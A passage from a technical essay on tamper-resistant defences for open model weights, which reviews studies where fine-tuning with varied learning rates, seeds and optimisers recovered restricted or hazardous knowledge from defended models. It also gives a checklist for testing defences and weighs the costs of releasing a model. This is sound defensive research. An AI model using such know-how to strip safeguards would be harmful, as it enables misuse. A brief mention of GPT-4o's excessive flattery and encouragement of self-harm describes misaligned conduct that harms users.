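Neither paper tests these explanations directly. A direct test would require changing one thing at a time, for example by running SOPHON for its full 800 rounds on CIFAR and STL, or by giving the CAFormer a restricted dataset with the same classes as the owner's.

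### A low score can mean a failed attack

The 37.8 per cent for plain non-transferable learning is also doubtful. In the run that produced it, accuracy on the owner's data fell from 83.9 to 23.9 per cent. The two datasets share their classes, so a network that had learned to recognise one would normally do reasonably well on the other. The fine-tuned SOPHON model still scored 68.0 per cent on the owner's data. Fine-tuning probably broke the non-transferable network, and someone adapting the model who saw this would try a different learning rate.

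Hong and colleagues also tried attacks that use less information than ordinary fine-tuning. Some used restricted pictures without labels. Another, designed specifically against non-transferable learning, used only a tenth of the owner's training pictures. The table gives the highest accuracy on restricted pictures for each kind of attack. CUTI-domain, H-NTL and CUPI-domain are later variants of non-transferable learning.

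| Defence | Labelled restricted pictures (%) | Unlabelled restricted pictures (%) | Owner's pictures only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain non-transferable learning | 37.8 | 52.8 | 44.3 |
| CUTI-domain | 15.9 | 63.8 | 61.0 |
| H-NTL | 53.3 | 42.1 | 63.7 |
| SOPHON | 72.9 | 56.7 | 60.1 |
| CUPI-domain | 58.4 | 43.6 | 60.6 |

CUTI-domain looks almost immune in the first column but reaches over 60 per cent in the other two. An adapter with labelled pictures can always ignore the labels, so the low figures in the first column reflect the fine-tuning recipe more than the defences. If the adapter can choose any of these attacks, SOPHON's deficit against plain non-transferable learning falls from 35 points to 20.

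It is still unclear how much of the head start survived. An ordinary network trained on the owner's data scored 65.7 per cent on the restricted data without any fine-tuning, so the adapter who fine-tuned the SOPHON model ended up with a better model than the undefended one as released. But the main NTLBench results include neither fine-tuning of that undefended network nor training from scratch on the adapter's pictures. If training from scratch reaches 60 per cent, plain non-transferable learning removed the whole head start, even against the best attack in the table, but if it reaches only 30 per cent, much of the head start remained.

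### How learning rates and seeds change the result

Defences for language models have also failed when other researchers tested them. Rosati and colleagues took ten earlier defences meant to keep a model from giving correct answers about dangerous biology, and fine-tuned the defended models to restore that knowledge. They varied the learning rate, repeated each run with three seeds, and counted the steps until the model scored above 60 per cent on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge.

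Ordinary fine-tuning defeated all ten defences at some learning rate. Eight of the ten defended models stayed below the target for the full 510 steps at the lowest rate tested for each, but all ten passed it within about 130 steps on average at the highest. TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning as SOPHON does, looked like one of the strongest defences at the lowest rate, where the defended model was at 31 per cent after 510 steps. At the highest rate, that model reached the target in 66 steps.

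The defences did slow the attack somewhat. At the highest rate, the defended models needed 20 to 126 steps, while an undefended model needed 10, although the undefended model also started with a higher score. The method from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filters the data before pre-training, lasted longest. But none of these delays costs an attacker much. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

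*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents TAR as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks it considers. For *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated three of those attacks with the TAR designers' code and released model, running each five times with different seeds. The designers had reported that two of the three failed completely and that the third raised WMDP accuracy from chance, 25 per cent, to about 45 per cent. These results all fell within the range of the repeated runs, but the most successful run of each attack exceeded 60 per cent, close to the undefended model's score.

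The same thing happened with RepNoise, a defence that trains a model to turn its features for harmful questions into noise. The original test code never shuffled the training examples, so every repeat of a run gave the same result. Once Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the strongest of five attack runs did about as much damage as an attack on an undefended model at two of the three learning rates. Using standard training software instead of the designers' own made the attacks on both defences more reliable.

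Averages can hide such failures. The TAR paper reports the mean result over 28 attacks, although 20 of them were variants of the same fine-tuning on one dataset. Suppose one run in five succeeds. The mean over many runs will make the defence look effective, but an attacker needs only five runs on average to succeed, so the defence multiplies the work of a successful attack by about five.

### A checklist for testing a defence

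These results suggest seven things to include in any test of a defended backbone.

1. Train from scratch on the adapter's pictures, with a separate search for good settings. Without this curve, nobody can tell whether 37.8 per cent is a success for the owner or the adapter.

2. Fine-tune the undefended model with the same pictures and budget. This shows how large the head start was to begin with. It also checks the test itself, because a recipe that can't adapt an ordinary model proves nothing about a defended one.

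3. Try several learning rates, schedules and optimisers, with several seeds for each promising combination, and report the best run as well as the mean. An attacker will keep the best run. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran 40 trials for each pairing of a language model and an attack. Rosati and colleagues recommend including optimisers that take account of curvature, because these easily overcame earlier defences.

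4. Vary the number and kind of pictures. A backbone usually helps most when the adapter has few, so a test with plenty of data may leave the defence little to remove. A test with very few may miss a defence that fails as the data grows. Pictures from outside the restricted domain belong in the test as well. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples, and it largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions.

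5. Give the tester a full description of the defence. Qi's team looked at how the loss changed while they fine-tuned the TAR model and saw it jump in the first few steps, because the gradients were extremely large. They suspected that the defence depended on this early instability, and an attack planned around that weakness then succeeded consistently. None of the original 28 attacks had covered it.

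6. Record the whole curve, and continue until it levels off. A model that resists for 400 steps is harder to misuse than one that fails after 50, even if both end at the same accuracy, as Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, point out. Stopping early is just as misleading. With Adam, the SOPHON model stayed at chance for ten epochs before its accuracy began to rise.

7. Measure accuracy on permitted tasks, both for the released model and after fine-tuning it on them, because a high score on the original task doesn't show whether customers can still adapt the backbone.

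Few defences have had a test like this. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which papers on new defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other groups tested defences, the best resisted several hundred.

### Resistance, a broken model or a weak test

When a defended model still does badly on the restricted task after fine-tuning, the second and seventh items on the list help explain why. In this table, a model "learns" a task if fine-tuning it clearly beats training from scratch.

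| Undefended model, restricted task | Defended model, permitted task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't learn | Either | The test is too weak, or there was no head start |
| Learns | Doesn't learn | The defence has damaged the backbone or blocks all fine-tuning |
| Learns | Learns | The model resists the attacks tried so far |

TAR shows how a damaged model can appear resistant to attack. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score an attacker could reach by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. But before any attack, the defended model scored about 18 per cent on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model. About 8 points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A model that has lost this much ability will also give poor answers to harmful questions.

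Dahlgren and Muhamed try to expose such cases with a single score. Every 100 steps they measure safety, the model's error rate on dangerous questions, and capability, its accuracy on general ones. They then add up the product over the whole attack:

∫ safety(t) · capability(t) dt

The TAR model averaged 0.917 for safety but only 0.144 for capability, and came last of eleven models. However, multiplying the two scores can hide weak safety. A model with a safety of 0.4 and a capability of 0.8 gets 0.32, more than twice the TAR model's score, even if an attack recovers its dangerous knowledge in the first few steps. An assessor should therefore look at the safety and capability curves separately. For an image backbone, accuracy on the owner's task after an attack matters little, since the attacker wants only the restricted task.

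A model can also break during fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues stop counting steps when a run either reaches the target or diverges, so a count of ten steps can mean a very fast attack or a ruined model. They therefore mark every result in which at least one run diverged. Readers couldn't identify these results from the final score alone, because some still average above 60 per cent. Divergence protects the owner if it happens under every setting within the attacker's budget. With TAR, a small change to the learning-rate schedule avoided divergence, and an attacker who knows how spectral deformation works can undo the deformation.

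Weak tests are especially misleading when the owner also uses them to tune the defence. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against an attack limited to 64 steps, with 2 per cent harmful examples in the data. On one model, this tuning cut the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was at least 0.82 for every version of both defences.

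A badly designed test can also exaggerate an attack. When Hossain's team looked only for the highest harmfulness score, fine-tuning reduced one model's general accuracy from 59 to 18 per cent, so its harmful answers may have been of little use. They therefore counted only attacks that reduced a model's general accuracy by at most a tenth. Even with this limit, the most effective attack on each of the 21 models they tested, five of them with defences, scored above 0.74 for harmfulness. Tests on image classifiers don't need such a limit, because accuracy on restricted test pictures already measures what the person adapting the model wants.

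Test results also depend on how the model's answers are read. An early version of the TAR model scored at chance on WMDP in the benchmark's usual format. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's chat format and read its full replies, it got more than 45 per cent right without any fine-tuning. The equivalent check for a classifier is to train a new last layer on the frozen backbone, which shows whether the features still separate the restricted classes.

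No test covers every possible attack, so testers need to report the limits of their tests along with the results. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The owner of a backbone could similarly state, for example, that someone adapting it with 5,000 labelled pictures and 50 GPU-hours, using any of the listed methods, did no better than by training from scratch.

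## Deciding what a defence is worth before release

Test results can guide a release decision once the owner knows who is likely to adapt the model and what they can spend. A defence that holds against 50 GPU-hours of training stops a student with one graphics card, but perhaps not a company that can rent a thousand.

### Which adapters a defence stops

Besides training the defended model for longer, training from scratch or distilling a copy, an adapter may be able to fine-tune somebody else's backbone, or download a version that others have already unlocked. Let C_best(p) be the cost of the cheapest option that reaches accuracy p, and C_ft(p) the cost of fine-tuning the undefended model. The defence stops adapters whose budget B lies between the two:

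C_ft(p) ≤ B < C_best(p)

Anyone with less money couldn't have adapted the original model either, and anyone with more can still reach p.

Suppose a model costs $50 to fine-tune for a restricted task, a defence raises this to $500, and training from scratch costs $20,000. The defence then stops people who can spend at least $50 but less than $500. If they can also download an undefended backbone and fine-tune it to the same accuracy for $80, the defence stops only those who can spend at least $50 but less than $80. The tenfold increase in cost would then make almost no difference to who succeeds.

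Casual users have the smallest budgets. They follow a published recipe on their own computer and mostly give up if it fails rather than search for better settings, so even a modest defence may be enough against them. The owner can test this by running popular fine-tuning software with its default settings. This group also includes customers who might remove a model's safety training by accident.

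A funded group that can't pre-train its own model is harder to stop. OpenAI imitated such a group before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight language model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, their own data and at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to make gpt-oss as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The resulting model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on most of the company's own tests, and OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" risk level in both areas. This contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The owner of an image backbone could likewise spend as much on adapting it as the richest plausible attacker would, then judge whether the resulting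 model is dangerous.

An organisation that can pre-train an equivalent backbone will get what it wants whatever the defence, though perhaps some months later.

### What budget should a defence assume?

Rosati, who leads much of the work on slowing down fine-tuning, had to answer this question in a discussion of his post *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*. A critic pointed out that his 2024 experiments tested one pass of fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, which costs very little compared with pre-training. The critic argued that a defence meant to stop open-source enthusiasts from removing a model's safety training should assume they can spend at least $1 million. For a government such as China's or a large terrorist group, the critic suggested assuming 1 to 10 per cent of the cost of training the model from scratch, and saw no promising way to make fine-tuning hard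 for anyone that well funded.

Rosati agreed that his simulated attacks had been very small and that nobody had yet worked out how a defence's strength relates to the budget needed to overcome it. He also accepted that a defence wouldn't affect groups able to train from scratch, but he thought it was still worth stopping everyone who couldn't afford to. He imagined a future in which models cost billions of dollars and governments can detect large training runs. In that future, he thought, a defence that made fine-tuning almost as expensive as pre-training would be quite valuable.

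That is a reasonable goal, but current defences fall far short of it, because the attacks that defeat them may cost only tens of dollars. A defence would have to raise that cost more than ten-thousandfold to stop the enthusiasts the critic mentions.

### Substitutes and shared copies

A defence is worth little if an undefended backbone of similar quality is already public. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI found that another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most biology tests, so it thought the release was unlikely to advance the state of the art among open models by much (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). By the same reasoning, even a perfect defence on gpt-oss would have done little to limit someone who wanted a model for biology.

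For an image backbone, the owner can fine-tune the best public alternative, such as DINOv3, on the restricted task with the same pictures and budget. If the alternative does better than training from scratch, it becomes the adapter's fallback. TEESlice leaves anyone who wants to build a forbidden application in this situation. The comparison is fair only if both models get the same treatment. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss for harm and note that they therefore underestimated what the other open models could do.

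Even if no substitute exists at release, one may appear soon. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites estimates that the best open-weight models trail the most advanced models by only 6 to 12 months. Owners should be careful about relying on a future substitute to justify a release, though, because the same argument can justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last.

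Shared copies also weaken a defence. If a group of enthusiasts spends $50,000 on removing it and puts the result online, everyone else gets that copy for free. The owner should therefore plan for the most capable person who would be willing to publish a copy without the defence, even if most people adapting the model have only a laptop. This already happens with safety training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and warns that there is no reliable way to stop people using copies already in circulation.

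Several things limit how much sharing weakens a defence. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that recovering a model efficiently requires data similar to what the owner used to train or lock it, which outsiders may not have. A criminal group might also prefer to keep an unlocked copy to itself. And a customer who doesn't want to remove a safeguard won't look for a version without it, so the defence still protects against accidents.

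### The falling cost of training from scratch

At most, a defence can make adapting a model as hard as training one from scratch, and training from scratch keeps taking less compute. For image generation, *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025) reports that early diffusion models took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours to train, and cites a 2024 method that matched Stable Diffusion with a hundredth of the GPU time.

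The photo-editing company Photoroom has published more recent figures. *We're open-sourcing our text-to-image model and the process behind it* describes training a model with 1.3 billion weights in under 10 days on 32 H200 data-centre processors, or at most 7,680 GPU-hours. For *PRX Part 3* (2026), the company trained a generator on the same number of processors in 24 hours, or 768 GPU-hours, for about $1,500. The pictures still had texture glitches and occasional odd anatomy, and the model struggled with very hard prompts, but Photoroom considers it clearly usable. The company later explained in *PRX Pixel* that the 24-hour run was a test of the recipe and that it trained its released model separately.

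The $1,500 run also relied on other people's models. Photoroom used synthetic training pictures and trained its generator to imitate some of DINOv3's features. Imitating features this way only requires running the model that produces them, so a defence that blocks fine-tuning wouldn't prevent it. Anyone who can run a locked backbone may be able to use it as a teacher to train a new model more cheaply.

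Fine-tuning is still far cheaper than training a generator from scratch for $1,500. Adapting an open generator to one person's face can take 15 minutes on a single consumer card, while Photoroom's run used about 3,000 times as many GPU-hours, on much faster processors. A very strong defence could therefore multiply the adapter's costs many times over. But it couldn't raise them much above $1,500 for anyone satisfied with a generator of Photoroom's quality, because they could train one for that amount instead, and many people can afford to.

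A narrower generator takes even less compute to train. *MiniDog* (2026) presents teaching material that lets students pre-train a generator of dog pictures in about an hour on four consumer graphics cards and fine-tune it in another 15 minutes.

Small classifiers now take so little compute to train that an adapter can pre-train their own backbone. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet to 66.2 per cent accuracy in about 18 hours on one RTX 4090 gaming card. Their longer standard training reached only 67.8 per cent. If an owner locks a backbone of this kind, an adapter can therefore train a replacement in less than a day on one machine.

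The absolute time lost can matter more than the ratio here too. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reports training a ResNet-50 on STL-10 for 120 minutes from scratch and 40 minutes when fine-tuning. These run lengths don't show how long each method took to reach the same accuracy, but someone who had to give up the backbone in this case would lose 80 minutes.

Cheaper computing doesn't help someone who has too few pictures to train a model on. Liu and Han trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 5,994 photographs of 200 bird species, and after 200 epochs it identified only 49.2 per cent of the test pictures correctly. For tasks like this, a defence can remain valuable for longer, provided that no public backbone makes up for the lack of pictures.

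The clearest long-term figure for training costs comes from language models. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that training a model at the level of GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in early 2026, a 600-fold reduction, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a backbone that costs $1 million to reproduce today would cost about $64,000 to reproduce in three years. Image backbones may follow a different trend, and fine-tuning becomes cheaper too. But an owner can't strengthen the defence in weights that people have already downloaded, so the release decision should use the costs expected over the model's useful life.

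### What permitted users pay

Defences that slow all fine-tuning, such as DLR-Lock, also raise costs for permitted users. If the defence in the earlier example also raised the cost from $50 to $500 for 2,000 legitimate customers, they would pay an extra $900,000 in total. That might be worthwhile if the defence kept a dangerous tool from many people, but not if a public substitute were available for $80, because the defence would then stop only people with between $50 and $80 to spend.

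The owner could give trusted customers the undefended weights, but a single leak would then undo the defence. A defence such as SOPHON, which is aimed at one restricted task, should in principle affect other users only through any accuracy the released model loses.

### Leaving restricted material out of pre-training

An owner can also try to withhold the head start by removing material about the restricted task from the pre-training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to know little of the biology that could help someone make a weapon, but to be otherwise normal.

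Their filter first searches every document for terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. It flagged about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents for containing enough of these terms. The owner can then use a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to keep, or remove them all, as in the strictest version. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

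The filtered models were then fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed from their training data. They resisted throughout, for more than ten times as long as models defended after pre-training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly broke the other defences but did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of the restricted subject.

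When Rosati and colleagues attacked the filtered model at their highest learning rate, it lasted only about 126 steps, compared with the 10,000 reported by O'Brien's team. Scoring may explain part of the difference. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full multiple-choice test, so O'Brien's team left out questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Different training text may also have contributed. Until someone explains the difference, an owner shouldn't rely on the 10,000-step figure.

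Even the 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two H200s, which would cost roughly $70 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Photoroom paid. O'Brien's team thinks good training data may be the bigger obstacle, since the biology documents and test questions they used belong to a collection that cost over $200,000 to produce. The filtered models could answer restricted questions when given a passage containing the answer, and no defence the team tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

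Partial filtering may achieve very little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as a similar model trained without this reduction.

All this evidence concerns language models, and filtering may work less well for image backbones. A language model needs specific facts to answer questions about viruses, but an image backbone can use general features learned from other pictures, as DINOv3's web version did on satellite images. Removing every picture of artillery might therefore leave most of the head start for an artillery detector. Filtering doesn't slow down permitted fine-tuning, though it does disadvantage people with legitimate work in the restricted area. The owner must choose what to remove before the most expensive part of training begins.

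### Licences, staged release and hosted access

Owners can also control who gets the model and on what terms. Although a licence doesn't slow fine-tuning, it may deter a large company that could easily overcome a technical defence but has money and a reputation to lose. It does little against anonymous users. In a staged release, the owner first gives access to a small group, watches for unexpected uses, and can still change the safeguards before publishing the weights. With hosted access, customers run and fine-tune the model on the owner's servers, so the owner can check who they are, monitor what they do and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI reversed an update to its hosted model GPT-4o in 2025 after outside testers found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm, but it couldn't have recalled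 the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Hosting also means that customers can't run the model offline or inspect its weights, and they may have to send private pictures to the owner. Keeping only some layers on the server would let customers do part of the computation themselves, but it adds delays, and researchers don't yet know how many layers an owner would have to hide. If misuse could cause serious harm and no comparable backbone is public, hosted access is probably the safest choice, since no current defence reliably stops a funded adapter who has the weights.
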